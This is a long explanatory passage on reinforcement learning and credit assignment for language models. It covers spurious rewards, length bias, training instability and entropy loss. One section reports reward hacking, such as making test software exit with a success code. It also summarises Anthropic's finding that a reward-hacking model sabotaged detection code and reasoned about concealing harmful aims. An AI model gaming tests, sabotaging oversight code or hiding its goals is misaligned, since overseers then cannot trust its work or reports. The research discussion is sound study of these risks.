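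On biology questions, where the hint was only the right answer, a correct response outscored a wrong one 81% to 92% of the time, and SDPO improved a different model's accuracy by 26.8% to 28.0%. Checking the scores before training therefore seems worthwhile, since it needs no training run. But passing the check doesn't mean the method will beat GRPO. Biology was one of the subjects where a well-tuned GRPO finished ahead of SDPO in the five-hour comparison.

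The choice of hint also affects the result. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, reports that privileged information lowered accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms in models that reason at length. According to the review, a hint is riskier the more it presupposes the solution, because the student may memorize the solution instead of learning to find it. A teacher that is given the answer doesn't need to explore or double-check, and a student trained to copy it may stop doing either.

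MRTPO avoids much of this by using the hint only to decide where the credit goes. On the database task, self-distillation from full reference solutions brought a 3-billion-parameter model to 59.0%, compared with 65.4% for GRPO and 68.6% for MRTPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model the gaps were smaller, with scores of 71.5%, 70.9% and 73.2% in the same order. Self-distillation lets the hint change the policy's training objective, so a misleading hint can train the policy away from behavior that earns reward, whereas in MRTPO it only puts the credit in the wrong place. In the test with shuffled weights, misplaced credit lowered the score by about two points.

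### Agents with many turns

When a language model acts as an agent, the software has to assign credit first to turns and then to the tokens within each turn. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers on credit assignment for language models from January 2024 to 31 July 2026, 56 of which proposed a new method. Of these methods, 21 deal with reasoning, 31 with agents or both, and 4 with groups of agents. They include sampling fresh continuations, Shapley values, process reward models, and hindsight analysis.

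Fresh continuations are harder to obtain for an agent. Feeding a partial response back into a model takes one pass, but retrying an agent's third turn means restoring the files, web pages and databases to their state at that point. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. If the software can restore everything, it can take the original action in some copies and an alternative in others, then compare the average rewards. Zhang shows that this gives an unbiased estimate of the difference the action made, given how the agent behaves afterwards.

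Hindsight methods work from completed episodes. Nguyen and colleagues set out an identity behind one such method, a relative of the hindsight credit in the previous section. Suppose an agent is repairing a program, and on its third turn it either runs the tests first or edits the code immediately. In 200 episodes that reached the same situation, the results were:

| Third turn | Successes | Failures |
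|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | 60 | 40 |
| Edits immediately | 20 | 80 |

The agent ran the tests in 75% of the successes and 33% of the failures. The method's credit for an action is the logarithm of the ratio between these two shares:

log(0.75 / 0.333) = +0.81

Editing immediately gets log(0.25 / 0.667), or −0.98. An action equally common in successes and failures gets log 1, which is zero.

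By Bayes' rule, this credit equals the change in the log-odds of success, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). The probability of success was 0.4 before the third turn and 0.6 after running the tests, so the log-odds rose from −0.41 to +0.41, a difference of +0.81 after rounding. The method therefore ranks actions correctly, though the credits differ in size from the true advantages of +0.2 and −0.2.

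A real agent almost never reaches exactly the same situation 200 times, so the table needs a substitute. Many methods use the language model itself, prompted with the outcome or with an account of what went wrong. The score has the same form as before, but the two shares now come from the model's output under that prompt instead of from counts of successes and failures. Bayes' rule no longer guarantees the ranking, so a score with a sound derivation can do no better than chance on competition mathematics.

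The model's reaction to a hint may also be too weak to use. *PR-OPD* (2026) studied agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, by having the model reread its own responses with a hint it had written. The paper argues that a hint can change the model's understanding of a situation without changing its token probabilities much, so those probabilities carry only a limited signal. It proposes learning from the model's internal representations instead.

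Agents may also act on information that the log doesn't record. Suppose a website has two versions, and the log doesn't show which one the agent saw. The agent always clicks the left button in version 1 and the right button in version 2, and it always succeeds. The left button might work in both versions and the right button only in version 2, which would make left the better choice overall. But the log would be the same if the right button worked in both versions and the left button only in version 1. Zhang uses an abstract form of this example to prove that a method that uses only the text, actions and rewards can get even the sign of the credit wrong.

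Ordinary policy gradients avoid this problem if the software records everything the agent saw, because the agent draws its actions at random and so tries both buttons in each version. A judge that reads a transcript afterwards lacks this protection, and its mistakes don't average out over more episodes.

Of the 42 papers that Zhang examined most closely, 32 proposed methods for cases where intermediate steps are hard to check, and 19 proposed methods for cases where an episode is hard to replay. He records whether each paper compared its method with the alternatives on equal budgets, but he does not rank the methods, because the papers used different tasks, models and conditions.

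## What gets reinforced by mistake

Unless a method assigns credit more finely, a reward raises the probability of every action the policy took in a successful episode. Over many episodes, the credit for actions uncorrelated with the outcome averages out. Actions that regularly accompany success remain reinforced, though some of them may not have contributed to it.

The random draws keep an irrelevant action from regularly accompanying success in any one situation. But training changes weights, and each weight affects many actions in many situations.

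Suppose a model chooses a careful or a careless method, then writes in a formal or a casual tone, with even odds each time. The careful method succeeds 90% of the time and the careless one 30%, and the tone makes no difference. A single weight raises the logits of both the careful method and the formal tone, because careful solutions in the pretraining text were usually formal. The average gradient for this weight is 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.3), or 0.15, all of it due to the choice of method. Once training has raised the weight by 1, the probabilities of the careful method and the formal tone have both risen from 50% to 73%.

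A behaviour can also earn the reward without serving the developer's purpose. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that trains models to answer questions about images without an answer key. The method rewards the answers that a model gives most often. Across 24 combinations of model and dataset, training changed 4,131 answers from wrong to right, as judged by an exact match with the reference. In 72.3% of these cases, the original response already contained an acceptable answer and training had only changed its form, for example from "A car" to "Car". The exact-match score rose by 3.36 points on average, while the share of responses that contained a right answer fell by 0.41 points.

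### Skinner's pigeons

The classic example of accidental reinforcement comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 paper *"Superstition" in the Pigeon*. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where food appeared at regular intervals, whatever they did. Six of the eight birds developed distinct habits. One turned anticlockwise around the cage, and another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner. Skinner argued that each bird happened to be making some movement when the food arrived, and that the food strengthened that movement, making the bird more likely to be doing it when the next food came.

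A policy trained without a baseline can pick up habits much as Williams's unit could settle permanently on the worse of two rewarded outputs.

Later researchers doubted that chance explained the pigeons' habits. In 1971 John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment and recorded the birds' behaviour in more detail. Nearly all the birds came to do much the same thing just before the food was due, usually pecking. Pecking took over even in birds that had usually been doing something else when food arrived, which is hard to explain if food simply strengthens whatever comes before it. Staddon and Simmelhag thought that expecting food brought out behaviour pigeons were already disposed to show. On this account, that disposition mattered more than which movement happened to coincide with the food.

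### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with a series of increasingly poor rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
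| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each response had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards therefore produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. But OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and spurious rewards left the Llama models about the same or made them worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards worked clearly better on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended. The other rewards changed its score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

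Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to a behavior that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had before training with random rewards. It wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code and made up the output. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. Forcing the original model to begin by announcing a solution in Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any further training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

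It is less obvious why random rewards would favour code, since their advantages average zero for every kind of response. Shao and colleagues suggested that the clip GRPO inherits from PPO favours tokens that are already likely. With the usual setting of 0.2, a positive advantage can raise a token's probability from 0.1 to only 0.12 before the clip stops it. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the clip never stops it from rising. But the clip does stop a negative advantage from lowering that token's probability below 0.72. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, but the clip limits only the downward pushes, which would favour the token overall.

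When the researchers removed the clip, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains, although some runs still improved by chance. The paper's first version left the exact mechanism open, but the revised abstract of February 2026 gives the clipping bias as the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree. In their training runs with the same model, accuracy often rose without the clip and sometimes fell with it. The clip affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculate that the unclipped part of an update is at least 17 times larger than the clip's correction. The experiments are stronger evidence than the calculation, because under random rewards the larger part points in a random direction at each step, while a small, consistent bias can build up.

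Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. In a group of 16 responses, they measure how much credit the correct ones lose when rewards are random rather than accurate. The average loss is 4 if eight responses are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. In both cases, this is all the credit the correct responses would have received with accurate rewards, so with random rewards they receive none on average. The calculation can explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why their accuracy rises.

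#### The dispute over contaminated problems

A simpler possibility is that the model had seen the test problems during training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. On a test published after the model's release, it completed none of the problems exactly and answered 2% correctly.

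Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems that it can't have memorised. Correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards made training unstable without reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the test's chat format, which had lowered its score before training.

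This is strong evidence that MATH-500 is a poor test for Qwen models, but contamination may not be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues obtained similar gains from random rewards with a Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's responses, while a smaller and possibly contaminated Qwen model gained much less. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches for layers that switch the network from reasoning to recall. But it classifies a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

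*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains from random rewards on synthetic problems, which makes leaked answers an unlikely cause. It compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, after its developers had begun adding more carefully chosen and task-focused text. Both versions trained on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs, and the later one gained 13.7. The number of wrong responses rewarded by chance was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference.

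In another experiment, random tokens replaced the mathematics questions. When the prompt still asked the model to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without that instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The best run is a generous measure, because selecting it requires the correct answers. Averages are fairer, but random changes to the model might also raise its average if it starts with low accuracy. The later version started at 13.5% in the first experiment, so it had much more room to rise than to fall.

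The cause is still disputed, but across the experiments, the result depended heavily on what the model could already do, much as in Staddon and Simmelhag's account of the pigeons. A higher score after reinforcement learning therefore doesn't show that the model learned from the reward. The published summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running the same training with spurious rewards as a control and testing several families of models.

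### Length that the reward did not ask for

GRPO's formula divides by response length, which can also favour behaviour that the reward doesn't. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this division treats short and long responses differently.

When a 1,000-token response and a 3,000-token response have the same advantage, each token in the shorter one has three times the weight, including the token that ends the response. If both responses are wrong, training discourages stopping early three times as strongly as stopping late. If both are right, it encourages stopping early three times as strongly. As a result, right answers tend to become shorter and wrong ones longer, even though the reward doesn't depend on length.

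DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO directly after pretraining, wrote longer and longer responses as training went on. Liu and colleagues argue that part of this growth may come from the bias created by dividing by response length, and not only from the model learning to reason at greater length. Their correction, Dr. GRPO, removes that division, along with the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. In their tests, it limited how much longer wrong responses grew without lowering accuracy. They found the same division by length in several widely used implementations of PPO, although PPO's original objective doesn't include it.

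*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation with a simpler training method. Models that learned from both right and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than models that learned only from right ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is small in GRPO, because the pushes from right and wrong responses roughly balance at each step. It adds that the bias matters more in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The balance would keep the average length stable only if right and wrong attempts looked alike until the end. If failing attempts read differently from successful ones before then, the model can learn to keep writing in the failing ones and stop early in the others.

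Most libraries now give every token in a group equal weight, which removes this difference. *λ-GRPO* (2025) calls such corrections only partial. A bias in the formula is still easier to fix than a false association in the data, because developers can read the formula and change it.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A response can reach the right number even if it contains two errors that cancel or guesses a pattern from a few cases. The checker returns a reward of 1, and training makes the faulty steps more likely. This certainly happens in individual episodes, so the dispute is about its effect over many episodes.

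*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) argues that outcome rewards favour correct reasoning on average, assuming that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 40% of its attempts, and that its sound attempts are right 90% of the time and its flawed ones 20%. The overall pass rate is 48%. A flawed response that happens to be right has an advantage of +0.52 before any scaling, and such responses make up a quarter of all successes. But the average advantage is +0.42 for sound reasoning and −0.28 for flawed reasoning, so flawed reasoning becomes less common over many attempts.

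Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K to measure this. It counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and correct reasoning. They report that reinforcement learning improved this score, even where the original model had seemed able to do as well, given enough attempts, when only answers were checked, as is usual. The result depends on how reliably a language model judged the reasoning.

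A 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues, which helped introduce process rewards, provides evidence on the other side. On school mathematics problems, rewarding only final answers led to about the same accuracy as giving feedback on each step. But getting the steps right as well required step-level feedback or a reward model that imitated it. With this, 3.4% of solutions with right answers contained faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system. The two results are compatible because outcome rewards can make flawed reasoning less common but still leave much of it.

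Wen and colleagues' conclusion also applies to flawed reasoning as a whole, and some kinds of flawed reasoning reach the correct answer more often than others. Suppose a model uses a sound method in 20% of attempts, a shortcut in 40% and careless guesswork in 40%, with success rates of 90%, 60% and 10%. The overall pass rate is 46%, so the average advantages are +0.44, +0.14 and −0.36. Training strengthens the shortcut until the overall pass rate reaches 60%, then starts to discourage it. If the model almost never tries the sound method, it could rely on the shortcut for a long time. If the shortcut works on every training problem, the reward can't distinguish it from the sound method.

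Dwarkesh Patel suggests that something like this explains why models can excel in programming competitions yet leave foreseeable bugs in larger projects. In the samples, models rarely show a general habit of stepping back to consider the best approach, but they commonly match a type of problem to a familiar solution, which often succeeds. This is a conjecture, and competition problems differ from large projects in other ways too. Rewarding only final answers can also change the written reasoning before them, making it a less reliable guide to how the model reached its answer.

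### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

A shortcut that exploits the checker, known as reward hacking, can succeed more often than doing the task properly. For example, a program can make the test software exit before running any tests, with a code that means success. Accurate credit assignment doesn't prevent this, because the hack did earn the reward.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied what else such a reward strengthens in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They took a pretrained model and trained it further on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training they knew were vulnerable to these tricks. The model learned to cheat, and the researchers tested it in situations where it had never been rewarded for misbehaving.

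When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, the model tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to hide harmful aims behind a reassuring answer. After standard safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning with a prompt that told the model reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The rewarded behaviour stayed the same, with the model still cheating in more than 99% of cases, but the measures of broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

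The policy gradient formula allows for this because the reward multiplies ∇ log π(a | s), and the situation s includes the prompt. The same cheating program with the same reward can therefore change the weights in a different direction when the prompt is different. The researchers' explanation resembles the example of the careful method and the formal tone. Text about cheating usually appears alongside other bad conduct, so making unauthorised cheating more likely may strengthen whatever the network uses to represent bad conduct in general. If the prompt permits the trick, the network is following instructions when it writes the same program.

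The experiment is good evidence that reward alone doesn't determine which disposition training strengthens, though it doesn't show which weights were responsible. The researchers gave the model knowledge of the hacks and chose tasks that allowed them, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often ordinary training would produce this result.

### Whether training makes reward the goal

It is tempting to assume that a policy trained on rewards will end up pursuing reward itself. Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment, argued against this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. His argument can be set out in four steps:

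1. In policy gradient training, the reward's role is to determine how the software changes the weights. It isn't something that the policy receives and enjoys.
2. These changes strengthen the computations that produced the rewarded actions.
3. During training, those computations are mostly about the task. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up.
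4. A policy would come to pursue reward for its own sake only if it had already chosen actions because they lead to reward, and training had strengthened that way of choosing. A robot that has never pressed the button itself has no such history, even if it later works out what the button does.

Turner concludes that deep reinforcement learning won't by default produce agents that mainly value reward. He thinks developers should ask which computations a reward will strengthen, rather than assume the reward describes the trained policy's goals.

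The first two steps follow closely from the update rule, but they apply less well to systems that plan. AlphaZero's search, for example, chooses moves because its network predicts that they lead to a win, so predicted reward guides its decisions by design. Turner's argument is mainly about policies whose aims, if they have any, come entirely from training.

The third step is more doubtful for language models, which have been trained on text about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before their first episode. If a model computes how the grader will score its answer, a success will strengthen that computation about reward. Ajeya Cotra, in a 2022 essay on how advanced AI might take over, argued that training would favour such computations. Wherever the people giving rewards make mistakes, a policy that aims for a high score will get more reward than one that does what they intended.

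Cotra's argument depends on the policy trying these strategies often enough for the rewards to strengthen them, and Turner's depends on what the policy happens to do early in training, so neither is enough to predict what a particular model will pursue. The Anthropic experiment partly supports both arguments, because the model learned to aim at passing the tests instead of doing the task. But it also showed sabotage and concealed aims, which training did not reward, and one change to the prompt removed most of this behavior while the rewards stayed the same. A policy that simply sought reward wouldn't obviously behave this way.

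## Slow learning and unstable training

Training can take a very large amount of experience, even when it strengthens the right behaviour. A run that has improved for thousands of updates can also collapse within a few hundred more. Imprecise credit assignment explains part of this. Other causes are that the policy generates its own training data and that small numerical errors build up in the software.

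### From 200 million frames to 400,000

DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN), published in 2015, learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. It estimated the return of every possible action and usually took the one with the highest estimate. It needed about 200 million frames of each game, or more than 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. The human tester it was compared with had practised each game for about two hours.

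Data efficiency has since improved by a factor of several hundred. In 2021, EfficientZero slightly beat the human benchmark on the median of 26 Atari games after about 400,000 frames per game, or just under two hours of play. It learned much more from each frame because it trained a model of the game to predict what would follow each action and used the model to plan. What happened next in the game provided labels for many of these predictions, so much of the extra information came from labels rather than rewards.

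### How accurate the gradients are

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, measured how closely the gradients used in training match the true gradient. They trained simulated robots with PPO and a related method, TRPO. Standard versions of both estimate each gradient from about 2,000 actions. For comparison, the researchers collected ten million actions from the same policy and computed a close approximation to the true gradient.

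On a humanoid robot, the usual gradient estimates matched the true gradient poorly. The cosine between the two was sometimes zero or negative, and a negative cosine means the update pointed slightly away from improvement. The estimates were worse on harder tasks and later in training. The robots improved anyway, presumably because many updates with a small positive cosine add up.

One reason for the decline is that 2,000 actions can contain very few independent attempts. They cover 40 episodes if a robot falls after 50 steps, but only two once it has learned to stay upright for 1,000 steps.

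The critics were also inaccurate. On a walking task, the critic fitted its training targets well, but its predictions were still about 50% away from the true returns. A more accurate critic would have made the gradients much less noisy. Even this critic helped a lot, though, since agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

Late in training, the objective that PPO optimizes was also a poor guide. Steps that raised it often lowered the true reward. For PPO, this still happened with several orders of magnitude more data, so noise wasn't the only problem.

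But more accurate gradients don't always mean faster learning. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) made a similar comparison with ten million samples. On Reacher, a simulated robot-arm task, the settings that performed better had less accurate gradients. Noise can help a policy escape a shallow local optimum. A low cosine is therefore good evidence that updates are imprecise, but it doesn't predict how fast a policy will learn.

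### What more compute buys a language model

Reinforcement learning at first used only a small share of the compute for training a language model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of it for R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor. Developers have since greatly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning, and they disagree about how much each further increase will improve their models.

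Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* gives a pessimistic answer, starting from two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. In one, giving the trained model 100 times more compute per question raises its score on competition mathematics from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more reinforcement learning raises the score from about 33% to 66%. The second line is about half as steep, so Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

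The figure depends heavily on how one reads the slope. A gain of 33 points for every hundredfold increase implies a factor of about 4,300, not 10,000. Ord also uses a chart for the later model o3, where a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%, which implies a factor of about 7,400.

Ord argues that these returns were acceptable only because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by about 9%. Once the two use equal compute, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. He also estimates that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. This estimate is much weaker because it multiplies two rough conversions, from pretraining to inference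 and from inference to reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, agrees that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting models make good use of longer outputs. But it considers Ord's data limited, because the charts have few points and OpenAI removed the compute figures from the originals. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the total cost.

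According to the reply, the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability also falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and the cost had fallen to roughly a third despite a higher price per token.

Khatri and colleagues provide the most systematic data, from experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They describe each training run with an S-shaped curve:

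R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after an amount of compute C, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes 81 times as much compute if B is 1, and 9 times as much if B is 2. In general, doubling B reduces this multiple to its square root.

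The ScaleRL recipe combines existing techniques. In one run with an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The predictions were for new problems from the same collection as the training problems, so they don't show how well the model would do on unfamiliar tasks.

Epoch AI points out that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as GRPO's on comparable tests. An improvement that large would cancel the difference between the two o1 charts if it carried over to the largest models. Whether it would is uncertain, because Khatri and colleagues used far less compute than OpenAI. Still, the comparison shows that the slope depends on the algorithm and isn't a fixed property of reinforcement learning.

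Ord links the poor returns to the small amount of information in each reward. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute as another method, its line on a logarithmic chart would lie further to the right but be just as steep. The line is actually flatter, so reinforcement learning must also become less efficient as training continues.

Longer episodes could cause such a fall. Suppose the length of responses grows in proportion to the number of episodes so far. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of episodes, so 100 times more compute produces only ten times more episodes, each still with one reward. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of episodes, its slope against the logarithm of compute would be half what it would be if episodes stayed the same length. This explanation is plausible, but the o1 charts can't confirm it because they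 don't show episode lengths.

### A policy that makes its own training data

In supervised learning, a bad update doesn't change the training data. The next batch still contains the right answers, so the network has a good chance of recovering. In reinforcement learning, the updated policy generates the next batch, so if it makes more mistakes, it also has fewer successes to learn from.

GRPO needs both right and wrong answers in a group, and the following table shows how often a group of eight contains both.

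| Pass rate | Groups with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 0.5% | 4% |

An update that cut the pass rate from 50% to 0.5% would therefore also remove nearly all the information the policy needs to recover.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a collapse of this kind in a model with 7 billion parameters. The model solved 60.8% of the MATH-500 problems at step 3,600 but only 0.2% by step 4,000, and its accuracy stayed near zero. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave an answer in the required format had fallen from 95.2% to 1.0%. Most groups then had no differences in reward, which left few updates that could reverse the collapse.

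Developers can interrupt this loop in several ways. ScaleRL stops overlong responses by inserting an instruction to give the final answer. It also leaves out groups with identical rewards and stops using problems once the model solves them in at least 90% of its attempts. Larger batches also help, since small batches in Khatri and colleagues' experiments often looked better early on but led performance to level off at a lower level.

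#### Why identical runs differ

The same loop magnifies differences caused by chance. Suppose a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and can't improve until its first success. One run in ten will succeed within about 105 attempts, while one in twenty will need more than about 3,000. A run that succeeds early starts learning sooner, produces better data and may move far ahead of a run that succeeds late, even though both use the same code and settings. Developers control this randomness with the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws.

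Ilyas and colleagues cite a finding by Henderson and colleagues that deep reinforcement learning is inconsistent, hard to reproduce and too sensitive to its settings. They also mention a claim that many of these problems disappear when each update uses more samples.

A strong pretrained model should reduce the role of luck, because it can already solve many of the training problems. The estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02 across three runs of ScaleRL. That is a small spread for reinforcement learning, but the recipe was chosen for stability, so we can't use these three runs to estimate the variation in less carefully designed methods. Even with a spread of 0.02, an improvement of one or two percentage points from a single run is hard to interpret.

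### Why progress stops and starts

Training curves often stay flat for a long time before they rise again. This can happen even with perfect credit assignment and no noise, because the gradient of the expected reward is proportional to the pass rate, so it is small when the pass rate is low.

Suppose a policy is trained on two unrelated problems, each decided by its own logit, with starting pass rates of 10% and 1%. As before, time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With exact gradients, the first problem reaches 50% after 13 units of time, and the second after 108. Between times 27 and 95, the average pass rate rises only from 46% to 54%. A plot of the average alone would show a quick rise, a long plateau and another rise.

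With labels, the two problems would reach 50% after about 3 and 6 units of time, so there would be no long plateau. GRPO would fall in between, at about 5 and 20 units with large groups, because it divides by the standard deviation.

Shared weights can make plateaus longer. When a policy is learning two skills, most successes come from the one it is already better at, so that skill dominates the updates. If those updates also make the second skill worse, the policy can't improve at the second until it has nearly mastered the first. Researchers call this ray interference. The policy then learns one skill at a time, even if learning both together would be faster.

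### When a critic learns from its own predictions

A critic can become unstable by itself when it learns from its own later predictions (bootstrapping), its predictions share weights (a case of function approximation), and its data come from a different policy (off-policy data). Textbooks call this combination the deadly triad.

In a standard example, the critic has only one weight, w, and predicts a return of w for situation 1 and 2w for situation 2. Situation 1 always leads to situation 2, and then the episode ends. All the rewards are zero, so the correct value of w is zero.

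With a discount of 0.99, the target for situation 1 is 0.99 × 2w, or 1.98w. This is higher than the prediction, w, whenever w is positive, so the update raises w. But raising w also raises the prediction for situation 2, so the target rises faster than the prediction and the gap between them grows. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, and after 100 updates w is more than 11,000 times its starting value.

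On-policy training prevents this because the critic trains on both situations equally often. The update for situation 2 compares the prediction of 2w with the actual return of zero and lowers w by 40%. Together, the two updates lower w by about 30%. The critic diverges only if the data contain situation 1 much more often than situation 2. This can happen when the data come from another policy or an unbalanced store of old examples.

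The combination doesn't always lead to failure. DQN had all three ingredients and still learned to play many games, partly because it computed its targets with a copy of the network that stayed fixed for thousands of steps at a time. GRPO avoids this danger because it has no critic, so its instability has other causes.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

Bad updates can lead to bad data, so it helps to collect new data before the policy has changed much. PPO's clip limits the change by ceasing to push a token's probability once it has moved by about 20%. The software then samples new responses, which may show that the change was a mistake.

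The clip limits how much a token's probability changes in each batch, but the changes can add up. If every batch lowered the same token's probability by the full 20%, it would fall from 0.5 to about 0.05 in ten batches. A probability can also move past the limit within a single batch, because updates for other tokens change the same weights.

Many developers also add a penalty, written as KL in the GRPO formula, for moving away from the original model. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a low-rank adapter could also keep the policy close to the original model. It might, because such an adapter can change the network in only a few independent ways.

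A Gemma model with about 1 billion parameters was trained on school mathematics, either by updating all its weights or by using a rank-16 adapter. With the adapter, the policy moved about a tenth as much as with full training, whether or not there was a penalty. With full training, the reward fell to zero without the penalty and ended at 3.0 with it. With the adapter, it reached just under 4.0 in both cases.

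Rottman and colleagues ran each setting once, for 300 steps, and describe their evidence as preliminary. Every run used a learning rate of 0.000005, about the level at which Miahi and Belilovsky found that full GRPO training became unstable. A lower rate might have kept the fully trained model from collapsing, so the experiment doesn't show that low rank is the only way to prevent the collapse.

### Losing variety

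A policy can also stop improving because it keeps producing the same kind of response. Entropy measures how spread out its probabilities are:

H = −Σ_a p_a log p_a

For the earlier policy with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the entropy is 0.83. If one action had a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy would be 0.11. A policy that always took the same action would have an entropy of zero and could never discover a better action.

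In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues found that GRPO removed nearly 90% of a model's entropy during training. According to their approximation, which builds on work by Cui and colleagues, entropy falls when actions that are already likely tend to have positive advantages, and it rises when unlikely actions do. A good pretrained model already gives right answers a fairly high probability, so rewards mostly reinforce answers that were already likely.

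Some loss of entropy is simply learning, because a policy that gives up wrong answers becomes less varied. But training also reduces the variety among right answers. Suppose a policy solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time and by geometry 30% of the time. Both methods always work, and the remaining 10% of attempts always fail. The average gradient for each logit is its probability multiplied by its advantage:

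Algebra: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
Geometry: 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03
Failure: 0.1 × −0.9 = −0.09

Algebra gains twice as much as geometry, although they are equally good. Even with no noise or misplaced credit, training that follows the exact gradient in small steps makes algebra four times as common as geometry by the time the pass rate reaches 99%, and ten times as common at 99.9%.

Taking several steps on each batch makes entropy fall faster. Petrenko and colleagues compared GRPO with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that compares each response with the others in its group. Their version of RLOO made only one update per batch and lost considerably less entropy than GRPO. They also prove that clipping limits how much entropy can change between batches, provided every token's probability stays within the clip's range. But a limit of 20% per batch would still allow entropy to fall by 89% in ten batches.

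#### Does the loss matter?

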